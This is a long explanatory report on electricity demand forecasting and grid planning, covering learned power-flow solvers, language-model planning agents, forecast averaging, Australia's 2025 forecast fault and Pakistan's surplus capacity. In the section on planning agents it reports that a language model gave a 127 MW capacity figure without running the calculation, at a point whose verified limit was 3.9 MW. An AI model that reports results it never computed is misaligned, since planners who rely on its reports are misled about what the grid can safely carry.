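*Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?* (Karkossa, Saretta and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the model PyPSA-Eur reproduces the way existing plants ran during Europe's energy crisis of 2022. The model was given historical demand, fuel prices and carbon prices, but in most countries it still used substantially less gas and more coal than the real power systems did. The paper attributes other discrepancies to generator outages, operating limits and policy interventions that the model leaves out. Since the model had the historical demand, a better demand forecast could not have closed these gaps.

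A retrospective test of an electricity system model needs more than one measure of accuracy, because a model can get the average level right and still miss the trend, which matters most for a long-term plan. *Using Retrospective Modeling to Inform Choices in Developing Bottom-Up Electricity System Models*, by Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte, evaluated modelled emissions in 31 European countries from 1990 to 2019 with five indicators. Some measure the size of the errors, while another compares growth.

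### How demand estimates decide which villages get the grid

Electrification models choose a supply for each settlement. OnSSET, a widely used open-source model, compares seven configurations in three groups: the national grid, mini-grids and stand-alone systems. A grid connection has the high fixed cost of building the line but a low cost per kilowatt-hour. Small solar systems have a low fixed cost but a high cost per kilowatt-hour, so expected demand largely determines which option is cheaper.

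For example, a village of 100 households might be 10 km from the nearest power line. Extending the line would cost $2,000 per kilometre a year. Grid electricity would cost $0.10 per kWh, and electricity from household solar systems would cost $0.50 per kWh.

| Demand per household (kWh a year) | Grid ($ a year) | Solar ($ a year) | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 24,000 | 20,000 | Solar |
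| 500 | 25,000 | 25,000 | Equal |
| 600 | 26,000 | 30,000 | Grid |

If households would use 600 kWh but the planner estimates 400, the village gets solar systems that are too small. As with power cuts, later records will seem to confirm the estimate. If the planner makes the opposite mistake in a similar village nearby, that village gets a grid line it doesn't need. The two errors cancel in the national total, but both villages have the wrong supply.

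Ranking villages by estimated demand increases the effect of errors in the estimates. A utility that can afford to connect 50 villages out of 500, and picks those with the highest estimates, will tend to pick villages where the estimate is too high. This is the optimiser's curse, and the errors in household surveys are large enough for it to matter.

*Using Mobile Phone Data for Electricity Infrastructure Planning* (2015) calculated the longest grid extension in Senegal that would still be cheaper than solar panels or a diesel microgrid. It varied the electrification level from 20 to 80 percent and population growth through migration from 0 to 13 percent. Migration had a modest effect compared with the electrification level, in large part because going from 20 to 80 percent quadruples the number of customers, while migration adds 13 percent at most. Even so, the result suggests that planners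 would find it more useful to learn how many households will connect, and how much electricity they will use, than to refine a migration forecast of that size.

### Learned power-flow solvers under heavy load

Planners need to check that the network can carry the power in a candidate plan. An optimal power flow calculation finds the cheapest combination of power station outputs that keeps every line, voltage and generator within its limits. A conventional solver starts afresh for each set of loads, which is slow if a study needs many thousands of sets. A neural network trained on solved cases can predict the answer directly.

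In *ML-OPF-Bench* (October 2026), Liu, He and colleagues compared such methods on standard test grids. They trained each method on 10,000 cases with ordinary loads, then tested it on similar cases, on more variable loads and on a heavily loaded, congested version of the grid. The table shows results for the full (AC) equations on a 118-node grid. The error is the average error in power station output as a share of average output, and the overload is how far the worst line exceeds its limit, averaged over all cases.

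| Method | Error, ordinary load | Error, heavy load | Overload, ordinary load | Overload, heavy load | Time per case, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 0.3% | 87% | 0.5% | 124% | 13 ms |
| Neural network trained with penalties for breaking limits | 1.1% | 69% | 0.5% | 257% | 13 ms |
| Linear regression | 0.5% | 101% | 0.2% | 338% | 20 ms |
| Neural network with solver-based repair | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 600 ms |

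More variable loads did much less harm. When the researchers roughly doubled the variation, the plain network's error rose to 1.5 percent and its average worst overload to 3 percent. The heavy-load test was harsher partly because it also changed the grid's operating limits. The repair method was given the new limits but the trained networks were not, so the test does not isolate the effect of load. Planners also face changes in load and limits together, because new plants and lines change the limits.

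Penalties during training did not help because the network learned the limits that applied under the old conditions. The network with repair stayed within the limits because a conventional solver corrected its answers, and this correction was necessary in every ordinary test case. The network with repair took 600 milliseconds, while the conventional solver alone took about 433. On a 300-node grid, it took 1.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for the solver alone, but the repair failed in 10.8 percent of cases.

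The trade-off between speed and cost was better for the simplified (DC) power-flow equations, which many planning models use. A method that moves the neural network's answer to the nearest one within the limits took 7 milliseconds under heavy load, compared with about 420 for the conventional solver. Its solutions cost 3.8 percent more than the optimum, which may be acceptable for a first pass through thousands of candidate plans.

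Under heavy load, the plain network's AC solutions appeared to cost 26 percent less than the true optimum because they violated limits that the optimum met, so costs alone would not have revealed the failures. An optimiser that used such a network to compare plans would tend to choose those where the network was most wrong. The planner should at least rerun the chosen plan, and a sample of the rejected ones, with a conventional solver.

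### Language-model agents that run planning models

Language models can also write or operate the optimisation model, but early results on writing it were poor. In *ProOPF*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (February 2026) collected 121 power-flow modelling tasks with expert solutions. Some tasks give the number to change, such as a 10 percent higher load at one node. Others describe a heat wave and leave the language model to infer that the lines can carry less power. Leading language models scored below 30 percent on these tasks, compared with over 90 percent on general optimisation tests.

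Agents are more dependable when they have to run a solver and report its result. During the development of *Grid-Mind* (2026), an agent that assesses new grid connections, the language model DeepSeek-R1 reported a capacity of 127 MW without running the calculation, at a point whose verified limit was 3.9 MW. In the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), the power-flow and car-charging agents that called a solver preserved its result in every case tested, and the outright failures came from language models working without one. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) likewise marks an agent's answer with a program that recalculates the engineering quantities and lists every limit the answer breaks.

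An agent can also run the right calculation but misjudge which results matter. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) found that four language models did well overall on three planning tasks. It recommends giving them more engineering knowledge, for example that a power-flow problem with no solution often points to a possible blackout, which is more serious than a rise in costs.

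*Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2026) went furthest by giving agents control of the whole planning loop. The agents, based on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, decided which technologies to allow, how much of each and how to operate storage. The open-source model PyPSA then optimised investment and hourly operation, and a second program checked the result on sample local networks. The agents read the results, revised the design and decided when to stop. They planned for New York, the US Midwest, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil under fixed carbon limits.

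All 40 searches produced a plan that passed the checks. For each region and year, the plans from the four agent set-ups were within 0.3 percent of each other in cost, and in Brazil their published costs were identical. In an earlier Texas run, an agent team removed a line upgrade to save 0.22 percent, then restored it after the feeder checks showed that the removal caused three hours of low voltage.

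The close agreement is limited evidence of what the agents can do. Every search started from a design that allowed all technologies up to their maximum, and PyPSA did the optimising, so the agents may have had little left to improve. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once. They propose comparing the agents with a fixed sequence of checks, which would settle how much the agents contributed.

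The plans also look very different from the official ones for 2035.

| Capacity in 2035 (GW) | Official plan | Agents' plans |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, wind | 49.6 | 120.2 |
| Brazil, solar | 29.2 | 96.7 |
| Brazil, batteries | 6.6 | 0 |
| South Africa, wind | 26.4 | 5.6–6.2 |
| South Africa, solar | 21.2 | 63.0–64.2 |

The solar rows exaggerate the difference because the official figures leave out 78 GW of small-scale solar in Brazil and 16 GW in South Africa. No similar omission explains the difference in the wind rows. Lee and colleagues' model has no construction schedule or permits, and its only options for new on-demand power are nuclear, storage and hydrogen. Four agents sharing those assumptions will agree with each other even if the assumptions are wrong. They also share the demand forecast, a prepared input that they could not revise.

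### Stochastic, robust and minimum-regret planning

Planners can put the uncertainty into the optimisation itself. Let C(x, s) be the cost of plan x in scenario s, pₛ the probability of that scenario and C*(s) the cost of the best plan for it. The main approaches minimise different things:

stochastic: Σ pₛ C(x, s)

robust: the largest C(x, s)

minimum regret: the largest C(x, s) − C*(s)

In the data-centre transmission study, weighting possible futures by probability is stochastic planning, and preparing for the worst is robust planning. Minimum-regret planning chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case overspend, measured against what the planner would have spent knowing the future. In a simple case with two possible levels of demand, the three methods produce three different plans.

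| Plan | Cost, low demand ($m) | Cost, high demand ($m) | Average cost if high demand has a 30% chance ($m) | Largest regret ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 200 | 130 | 45 |
| Medium | 130 | 160 | 139 | 30 |
| Large | 155 | 155 | 155 | 55 |

Planners would choose the small plan under stochastic planning, the large one under robust planning and the medium one under minimum regret. The stochastic choice depends on the 30 percent probability, because above about 43 percent the medium plan has a lower average cost than the small one. Wiest, Turan and colleagues (2026), in *Low-regret pathways for the energy transition under uncertainty*, point out that such probabilities are hard to determine for decades ahead, and that the calculation grows quickly as planners add scenarios and decision stages.

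Robust planning does not require probabilities, but the planner has to decide which futures are bad enough to leave out. One extreme scenario can determine the whole plan, and Wiest and colleagues warn that the results can be too cautious.

Minimum regret also works without probabilities, but the plan it selects depends on which others are considered. For example, if a very large plan is added that costs $200 million under low demand and $100 million under high demand, its largest regret is $100 million, so the rule would not select it. But it lowers the best possible cost under high demand, which raises the medium plan's largest regret to $60 million. The large plan's largest regret is still $55 million, so the rule now selects the large plan.

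Wiest and colleagues used regret to assess strategies for Switzerland to reach net zero emissions in 2050. They ran an energy model for 1,000 scenarios that varied population, the economy, technology costs, import costs, behaviour, climate and weather. They picked three strategies from the resulting plans and calculated the regret of each in every scenario, which is how much more it would cost than the best plan for that scenario.

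| Strategy | Average regret (CHF bn) | Average of the worst 10% (CHF bn) | Largest regret (CHF bn) | Scenarios where it is best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep gas heating and remove the carbon dioxide | 2.4 | 6.3 | 13.1 | 54% |
| Switch to heat pumps early | 3.2 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 39% |
| Switch to heat pumps late | 3.0 | 5.5 | 11.6 | 7% |

The strategies would heat Swiss homes in very different ways, but their average regrets are only 0.5 to 0.6 percent of the total cost of CHF 505 billion. The best strategy depends on how much risk the government will accept. Keeping gas has the lowest average regret, switching late does best in the worst tenth of scenarios, and switching early has the smallest maximum regret. Averaging over 1,000 equally weighted scenarios also reintroduces probabilities, because it treats each scenario as equally likely.

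The small percentages are probably somewhat too low. Each strategy came from plans that were optimal in some scenario, so the comparison contains no really bad strategies. The model also has complete information about each scenario's future when it fills in the details that a strategy leaves open. Technology costs affected regret most, followed by behaviour, which changes energy demand. Population and economic growth, the usual inputs to a demand forecast, mattered less.

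All of these methods can fail if the scenarios vary the wrong feature of the forecast. In the two-plant example, a planner might make three scenarios by scaling the flat forecast up and down by 5 percent. The highest peak would be 1,470 MW, so even the robust plan would be 30 MW short of the actual 1,500 MW. To find that the plan has too few peakers, the planner would need scenarios that vary the hourly shape of demand as well as the total.

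## Relying on a single model

A planner who uses one forecast and one optimiser has nothing to compare the result with. Searching for near-optimal plans does not solve this, because they all come from the same model and demand figures. A second model can expose an error only if it could have given a different answer.

### Three ways to depend on one model

In the simplest case, a planner uses one model for one decision. A utility might forecast its peak demand with a random forest and buy capacity to match. If the forest cannot predict above its training range, the utility has no higher forecast from another model to make it question the result.

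Many organisations in a country may also reuse one official forecast. Suppose ten distribution companies of equal size each forecast their own demand, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percent. Some forecasts will be too high and others too low, so the error in the companies' combined purchases has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percent. If all ten use the same official growth rate instead, they all err in the same direction, and the standard deviation of the combined error is 5 percent. Their plans will also be consistent with each other, which a reviewer could mistake for evidence that the forecast is right.

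Power producers and other companies in Europe feed grid operators' official day-ahead forecasts into their own predictions and trading decisions. *How good are TSO load and renewable generation forecasts*, by Kazmi and Tao, examined these forecasts in 16 countries, covering load from 2015 to 2021 and wind and solar output from 2017. The errors were highly autocorrelated, meaning that an error in one hour tended to persist into the next, so an outsider could probably have improved on the forecasts by correcting for recent errors.

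The last kind of dependence is harder to notice, because an organisation may run several models that share data, assumptions or a supplier. The language-model planning agents, for example, shared an optimiser and a demand forecast. Kazmi and Tao warn that weather forecasts, which feed into predictions of both demand and renewable output, greatly increase the risk of correlated errors across neighbouring countries. The operators do not publish their methods, so nobody outside can tell whether two of them use the same data. Pretrained models could add to this dependence. If twenty utilities fine-tune the same one, their forecasts will probably share many of the same weaknesses.

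### What averaging can and cannot do

Suppose a planner averages n forecasts whose errors each have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of the average adds up n individual variances and n(n − 1) shared terms, then divides by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding models shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so the standard deviation never falls below σ√ρ. The table shows the standard deviation for forecasts with a σ of 5 percent.

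| Number of forecasts | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 3.6% | 4.5% |

Averaging five equally accurate forecasts cuts the error by more than half if their errors are independent, but barely improves on a single forecast if their errors correlate at 0.8. Two such forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.5 do better than twenty whose errors correlate at 0.8. A planner buying one more model should therefore choose one that uses different data or a different method, even if a variant of the existing model would be cheaper.

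The formula covers only errors that vary around zero. If five models are all 10 percent too low because they leave out electric cars, their average is also 10 percent too low. With independent random errors of 5 percent on top, the typical total error (the root mean square) falls from 11.2 percent for one model to 10.2 percent for the average of five. The models will also agree fairly well, which makes the omission harder to notice.

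Tree-based models share a bias because their forecasts stop rising when temperatures exceed those in the training data. Averaging a random forest with gradient-boosted trees would therefore not correct the demand forecast for a record heat wave. A linear model or a physical model of air conditioning would at least give a different forecast.

Averaging forecasts partly cancels biases in opposite directions, but planners cannot count on the forecasts erring in both directions. In one well-known comparison, most of the western US utilities overestimated their growth, so an average of their forecasts would also have been too high.

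### When the best single model wins

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and finds broad agreement that simple, equally weighted averages of forecasts are hard to beat. In an early forecasting competition with 1,001 series, a simple average outperformed the individual methods. In the more recent M4 competition, an equally weighted combination came third for yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall for single-number forecasts. These competitions covered many kinds of series, so they are only indirect evidence about electricity planning.

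The review also gives reasons why an average can fail. Forecasters usually train their models on overlapping information with similar methods, so few of the errors cancel, and including inaccurate models can make the combination worse.

For the Turkish provincial forecasts, averaging the models would probably have been less accurate than using the best one alone. The random forest had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 17.4 percent, and the linear regression and the neural network did much worse. If the three models had always erred in the same direction, their equal average would have had a MAPE of 33.2 percent. Their errors would have had to offset each other enough to cut that figure by nearly half for the average to beat the random forest. The researchers did not test this average, but a planner who had already seen these results would have little reason to use it.

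Giving the better model more weight seems the obvious solution. In 1969 Bates and Granger derived the weights that minimise the variance of a combined forecast. For two unbiased models, the weight on the first is:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the better model has a typical error of 3 percent and the worse one 6 percent.

| Method | Error, independent models | Error, correlation of 0.8 |
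|---|---|---|
| Better model alone | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Equal average | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Best possible weights | 2.7% | 2.7% |

If the two forecasts have independent errors, the best weights are 80 and 20 percent. With a correlation of 0.8, they are 133 and minus 33 percent, so the planner subtracts part of the worse forecast to remove the error they share. This works only if the estimated correlation is right. If the true correlation is 0.5, the same weights give an error of 3.5 percent, and the planner would have done better with the first model alone.

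Ten past forecasts are too few to tell these cases apart, since an estimated correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. Long-term planners often have fewer than ten. This difficulty helps explain the "forecast combination puzzle", in which simple averages of forecasts are often more accurate than weighted averages that should be better in theory.

Wang and colleagues also report that combining models can help when the relation between inputs and demand breaks, if they adapt at different speeds. Fast adaptation helps in a lockdown but not in a short heat wave. Nobody knows in advance which kind of change is coming, so using both a fast and a slow model is a reasonable hedge.

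The median of several forecasts gives better protection against a gross fault than the mean. If three forecasts for a solar farm are 100, 95 and 0 MW, the mean is 65 MW and the median is 95 MW. But if two of the three come from one supplier whose software fails and outputs zero, the median is also zero.

### The Australian forecasting fault of August 2025

In Australia's eastern electricity market, a central program sets output targets for power stations every five minutes. For large wind and solar farms, it needs a forecast of how much each could produce in the next interval. AEMO, the market operator, makes these forecasts itself, but AEMO's *Semi-scheduled generation dispatch self-forecast assessment procedure* describes a trial, begun in 2018, that gives preference to the farms' own forecasts. AEMO expected smaller errors. The farms had another reason to take part, according to WattClarity's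 *Self-forecasting*, because a good self-forecast can reduce or remove their share of the cost of regulating grid frequency.

Many wind and solar farms bought their forecasts from the same company. On 19 August 2025 that company updated its software, and from 11:45 to 12:15 the forecasts for 34 farms were wrongly set to zero, according to AEMO's declaration, reproduced in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (McArdle, 2025). The central program gave the farms targets of 0 MW, but they were not obliged to cut their output. Many of them kept generating much as before, while the program planned the rest of the system without counting their power.

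Too much generation pushes up grid frequency, which in Australia should be close to 50 hertz. According to AEMO's quarterly account, quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025), the frequency left its normal band at 11:52 and peaked at 50.21 hertz at 12:06, against an upper limit of 50.15. The gap between targets and actual output peaked at about 1,700 MW. AEMO bought more of the service that lowers frequency, and the forecast supplier found the fault and withdrew all its forecasts. AEMO's systems then switched automatically to AEMO's own forecasts, and the frequency settled after about 19 minutes.

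AEMO later summarised the event in its *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026), putting the time outside the band at about 15 minutes. The report warns that such an event uses up the reserves that protect the grid against other failures. If a large power station had tripped in those minutes, failures could have cascaded. AEMO plans to examine the risk further in its 2027 review.

The disturbance was large because the farms shared a forecast supplier. The 1,700 MW was spread over 34 farms, an average of 50 MW each, and a forecast failure at one farm alone would barely have affected the grid. AEMO had a second forecast for the same farms throughout, but switched to it only after the supplier withdrew the faulty one. An automatic comparison of the two forecasts could have raised an alarm at the first interval, since dozens of farms do not normally drop to zero together around midday.

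AEMO moved the farms to its own forecasts until it was satisfied that the risk had passed, and the supplier changed the way it releases software. Relying on AEMO's forecasts alone would not be safe either. Its central system had a fault from March 2012 to April 2016, according to AEMO's *AWEFS UIGF Scheduling error 2012 to 2016*. When farms were under output limits for several intervals in a row, the system sometimes forecast less than they could generate. Their targets then swung up and down, and in some cases dwindled to zero.

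The central system also had an outage on 11 March 2025, five months before the supplier's fault. Corbet reports in *AWEFS and ASEFS dispatch availability forecast outage on 11 March, 2025* that the farms' own forecasts appeared unaffected, while about 3,700 MW of available generation that relied on AEMO's forecasts seems to have switched to a simple substitute. So each source kept working when the other failed, which is a good reason to keep both.

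The program that sets the targets is harder to duplicate. In August 2022 AEMO installed a change to it after internal testing, months in a trial environment and independent certification. AEMO's *NEM Dispatch Engine constraint calculation error 10 August 2022* describes how the change still caused an error in live use and AEMO had to reverse it.

None of these faults shows that a machine-learned model forecast badly. The cause in August 2025 was a software release, and a supplier of conventional forecasts could have made the same mistake. The incident involved forecasts made minutes ahead, and a large error in those shows up in the grid frequency almost at once. But if twenty utilities bought their ten-year forecasts from one company, a faulty update could affect all their plans, and no instrument would show it. AEMO already lists its reliance on other companies' simulation software and models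 among the risks to its own power system studies.

### Brazil's official chain of models

Brazil gets much of its electricity from hydropower, so its grid operator has to decide every week how much water to use now and how much to save. The operator relies on three linked optimisation models from the research centre CEPEL. NEWAVE plans several years ahead in monthly steps, DECOMP covers the coming weeks, and DESSEM schedules the next few days in half-hour steps. Each model passes a value for stored water to the next. The market operator uses the same models to calculate the spot price.

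The models compare the value of keeping water with the cost of burning fuel today. For example, a megawatt-hour of stored water might save $200 of fuel if next year is dry and $20 otherwise.

| Chance of a dry year | Value of stored water ($ per MWh) | Run a $50 thermal plant now? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (model) | 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 20 = 38 | No, use water |
| 25% (true) | 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 20 = 65 | Yes, save water |

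A model that puts the chance of drought at 10 percent when it is really 25 percent will use too much water, leaving reservoirs too low when the drought comes. Relying on river records from wetter decades could cause this underestimate. A long-term model that leaves out some of the limits on power lines or river flows could also lead to overuse, because its plan would depend on using water later in ways that the real system does not allow.

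In a market where companies submit their own bids, some reservoir owners might expect a drought and ask for more, and everyone else would see the higher price as a warning. In Brazil, the same chain of models produces both the schedule and the official price. If the chain undervalues water, the price is also too low, and buyers and investors take it as a sign that water is plentiful when the models have only assumed so. The models give extra weight to the driest scenarios, which offsets some optimism, but nobody can tell from the price alone whether it offsets enough.

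The chain uses conventional optimisation and a statistical model of river flows, not machine learning. A learned inflow model might be more accurate, but if it fed the same schedule and the same price, its errors would be just as hard to see.

### Comparing regional and local forecasts

Planning organisations often already have two forecasts of demand. A top-down forecast starts from the economy and population of a whole region, while a bottom-up forecast adds up individual substations, customers and new projects. *Long-Term Load and DER Forecasting* (Giraldez, Mandelman and colleagues, 2025), a report by an industry task force, notes that the two often conflict for the same area. Planners have to allow for local peaks that occur at different times, check that both forecasts include the same components, and divide regional figures among local areas.

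Suppose the local peak forecasts in a region add up to 2,260 MW and the regional model forecasts a peak of 1,880 MW. Most of the 380 MW gap may arise because local areas peak at different times. In India, the sum of local peaks is 1.13 times the combined peak. Dividing the local total by that ratio gives a combined peak of 2,000 MW, which is 120 MW above the regional forecast.

The planner then finds that the local forecasts include a new 90 MW factory. The regional model has no separate entry for the factory, but the model's economic growth figure may already reflect its output. If so, adding the factory to the regional forecast would count it twice, and the 120 MW gap needs another explanation. If not, the regional forecast should rise to 1,970 MW, and only 30 MW of the gap remains unexplained. Giraldez and colleagues identify this kind of double counting as a main difficulty with data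 centres and large factories, and describe a similar problem with electric vehicles.

Comparing the regional forecast with the sum of the local forecasts cannot show which is right, but it can lead the planner to a specific, answerable question. The comparison is useful only if the two forecasts were made independently. If the local figures come from dividing the regional total among substations, they will always add up to it, so their agreement is not evidence that either forecast is right. Statistical reconciliation, which adjusts forecasts at every level until the totals match, also removes any disagreement, so a planner should record and investigate the original gap first.

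### One agreed forecast and an independent challenger

A country has good reasons to settle on one forecast. If the grid company plans for 12 GW and the companies building power stations plan for 10 GW, customers may pay for lines they don't need. Publishing a single forecast also makes its producer easier to hold to account, because everybody knows who produced it and can compare it with what happened. If several forecasts are in circulation, each party can quote the one that suits it, such as the highest for a company that wants to build or the lowest for a government that wants low bills.

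These arguments support using one forecast in decisions, but a second can still be used to check it. A challenger model is an independent forecast used to test the official one. It should use different data where possible, and its team should finish the work before seeing the official result, since forecasters who know the expected answer may adjust theirs towards it. When the two differ by more than an agreed amount, the official forecaster has to explain why, to a regulator for example, though the official figure may well stand.

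The agreed amount depends on how similar the models are. If both have a typical error of σ, the typical gap between them is:

σ√[2(1 − ρ)]

If each model's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5 percent, the gap between two models' forecasts has a standard deviation of 7.1 percent when their errors are independent and 3.2 percent when the errors correlate at 0.8. A gap of at least 8 percent would appear about one time in four between independent models but only about one time in ninety between the similar ones, so in the similar pair it would suggest a fault in one of them. A challenger model that closely resembles the official one is therefore useful for detecting data errors and software faults, but much less useful for detecting a wrong assumption about data centres or air conditioners, because it probably shares that assumption.

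A ministry with little money could run a simple regression on separately collected data alongside its main model. The regression may be worth the cost even if it is less accurate on average, as long as the ministry uses it to question the official forecast and does not automatically average the two.

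## What forecasts that are too high cost

When demand turns out lower than expected, a planner can lower the next forecast within a year, but power stations already built and contracts already signed are much harder to undo. Customers or taxpayers may pay for them for decades, and the resulting price rises can push demand even further below the forecast.

### How growth errors compound

Pakistan's official generation plan includes a high case in which electricity demand grows by 4.4 percent a year. If a planner builds for that rate and demand grows by only 2 percent, the overestimate after n years is:

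(1.044 ÷ 1.02)ⁿ − 1

| Years ahead | Forecast (today = 100) | Actual | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 102 | 2% |
| 5 | 124 | 110 | 12% |
| 10 | 154 | 122 | 26% |
| 20 | 237 | 149 | 59% |

For a grid with a peak of 25 GW today, the ten-year error amounts to 8 GW of power stations. Even if nobody built any more, demand would take almost 12 years to catch up if it grew at 2 percent a year, and 47 years at 0.5 percent.

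Updating forecasts regularly limits the damage. If plants take five years to build and the planner starts each new forecast from actual demand, the surplus settles at about 12 percent, even if the assumed growth rate stays too high. A government loses this protection if it signs ten years' worth of contracts at once.

### From a fixed payment to a higher tariff

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for a plant's capacity or output even if nobody uses it. The guarantee makes the plant easier to finance, which can be a good bargain if the forecast is right. It also moves the risk of a wrong forecast from the investor to the buyer, often a state-owned utility.

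Suppose such a utility owes $6 billion a year in fixed payments and spends 4 cents on fuel for each kilowatt-hour. If it sells S terawatt-hours a year, the price that covers its costs, in cents per kWh, is:

price = 4 + 600 ÷ S

The utility expected to sell 100 TWh at 10 cents, but at that price customers want only 80 TWh. The price has to rise to 11.5 cents, and some customers respond by using less or leaving. How much demand falls depends on the price elasticity, roughly the percentage drop in demand when the price rises by 1 percent.

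| Price elasticity | Final price (cents per kWh) | Final sales (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 11.7 | 77.5 |
| 1.0 | 16.0 | 50 |
| 1.5 | No price covers the costs | – |

*Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) examined the plans of twelve western US utilities. About half reported a price elasticity, always between 0.1 and 0.2. Those plans date from the mid-2000s, when few customers could generate their own power. Cheap solar panels make it much easier for customers to leave, so a utility that still assumes an elasticity of 0.2 may badly underestimate how many it will lose if it raises prices.

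If a government holds the tariff below cost, the utility builds up debt instead. High forecasts can be expensive even without long contracts, as PJM's capacity auctions show.

### Pakistan's falling grid sales

Grid electricity sales in Pakistan fell from 125 TWh in fiscal 2022 to 111 TWh in fiscal 2025, which ended in June 2025. Over roughly the same period, behind-the-meter and off-grid solar capacity grew from 7 to 31 GW. If total fixed payments to power stations had stayed constant, the fall in sales would have raised the fixed payment per kilowatt-hour sold by 13 percent.

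The payments are hard to cut. Many of the thermal plants have government guarantees and capacity payments linked to the dollar, according to the Payne Institute's *Pakistan's Solar Surge*, so Pakistan owes the money whether or not the plants run. A weaker rupee makes the payments more expensive. As grid sales fall, the remaining customers pay more per unit, which encourages more of them to buy solar panels.

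Pakistan also has far more capacity than it usually needs. Installed capacity was 49,651 MW at the end of March 2026, according to BOL News' *Pakistan shifts toward cleaner energy as installed capacity hits 49,651 MW*. Of this, 7,319 MW is net-metered solar, from panels whose owners can feed spare power into the grid, according to The Express Tribune. The other 42,300 MW or so is 57 percent above the official peak demand of 26,950 MW for fiscal 2025. The usable surplus is smaller because river flows and wind vary. It is largest around midday, and daytime demand on the national grid has dropped to 12,000 MW, according to Geo News' *Nepra gives nod to decade-long $47bn power expansion plan* (2026).

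### What the plan for 2025 to 2035 assumes

The Independent System and Market Operator's *Indicative Generation Capacity Expansion Plan* (2025) has three main demand cases. The cost in the table is the present value of building and running the system until 2035.

| Case | Economic growth a year | Demand growth a year | Peak in 2035 (MW) | Installed capacity in 2035 (MW) | Cost ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
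| Low (reference) | 3.5% | 2.6% | 35,521 | 62,657 | 47.1 |
| Medium | 5.0% | 3.5% | 39,132 | 66,459 | 49.0 |
| High | 6.4% | 4.4% | 43,069 | 70,720 | 51.2 |

The planners used ordinary regression to make the forecasts, and the plan does not mention machine learning. They fitted one equation each for households, businesses, industry and farms, with inputs such as economic output, electricity prices and the number of customers.

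Demand had been declining, so the energy ministry told the planners to move the base year to fiscal 2024. After consultations, they held demand flat for one year and then applied the reference case's growth rate of 2.8 percent a year, which was the average rate in the forecast they had submitted in April 2024. This corrected the starting level, but the planners did not rerun these equations to update the growth rate.

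The revised plan that Dawn's *Country needs over 70,000MW more by 2035* (2026) reported in April has the same demand cases and capacity totals. Dawn and Geo News' *Pakistan needs up to 70,720MW extra by 2035 amid demand risks* both describe the totals as additional capacity, but the totals include existing plants. IANS's *Pakistan faces huge risk in $58 billion power sector plan* (2026) puts the additions at 26,045 MW. The $58 billion in that headline covers transmission and generation.

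The revision mostly changed the plan's supply side. Business Recorder's *Nepra raises questions on proposed IGCEP 2025-35* (2026) lists delays to three large hydropower projects and the inclusion of 3,109 MW of renewable projects. It also reports that the planners regard the fall in grid consumption as temporary. That seems optimistic, since a household that has paid for solar panels will probably use them for twenty years or more. The planners also assume that additions of net-metered solar outside Karachi will fall from 2,400 MW in fiscal 2025 to 120 MW in 2035.

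Pakistan's regulator, NEPRA, had similar doubts. In May 2026 it asked why the demand projections appeared unrealistic, what justified new capacity when there was already a surplus, and why nobody independent had reviewed the plan. It approved the plan conditionally on 11 September, but IANS reports that all three of its members recorded dissents or separate observations. NEPRA also rejected a $900 million investment in batteries.

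### Is demand in Pakistan rising or falling?

Recent figures on Pakistan's electricity demand seem to contradict each other, mainly because they measure different things. TaiyangNews' *Pakistan's Distributed Solar Drives Electricity Demand Growth* reports that total electricity use, including power from customers' own panels, rose by 33 TWh (21 percent) between fiscal 2023 and 2025. Output from those panels rose by 36 TWh, from 15 to 51 TWh, so supply from other sources fell by about 3 TWh.

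Grid sales fell by 14 TWh from fiscal 2022 to 2025, and most of that drop probably came in fiscal 2023, a year of economic crisis. This fits the official plan's records, which show generation on the main national system falling from 143.0 to 129.5 TWh in fiscal 2023 and by only another 2.1 TWh the following year. Solar therefore seems to be a better explanation for why grid sales didn't recover than for the initial drop.

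Generation then rose from 89.8 to 92.8 TWh, or 3.4 percent, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to official figures reported by BOL News. Yet in May 2026, Business Recorder still reported a sharp decline in grid consumption. The decline may cover a longer period, and the generation figure may include power from net-metered panels.

Official short-term forecasts of grid demand have come down. NEPRA assumed growth of 2.8 to 5 percent for the year to June 2026 in its *Projection of Power Purchase Price for FY 2025-26*, and 1 to 2.5 percent for calendar 2026. For January to June 2026, which both projections cover, the later normal case is about 2.4 percent lower. The figures suggest that grid demand has stopped falling steeply but has not returned to strong growth.

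If peak demand grew by 1 percent a year from 26,950 MW, it would reach about 29,800 MW in 2035. The plan's reference case would then be about 5,800 MW, or 19 percent, too high. The peak could still grow faster than sales, because solar panels supply little power on hot evenings. The system's load factor has already fallen from above 70 percent to below 60 percent. Pakistan may therefore need much of its capacity for only a few hundred hours a year, while selling fewer units of electricity to pay for it.

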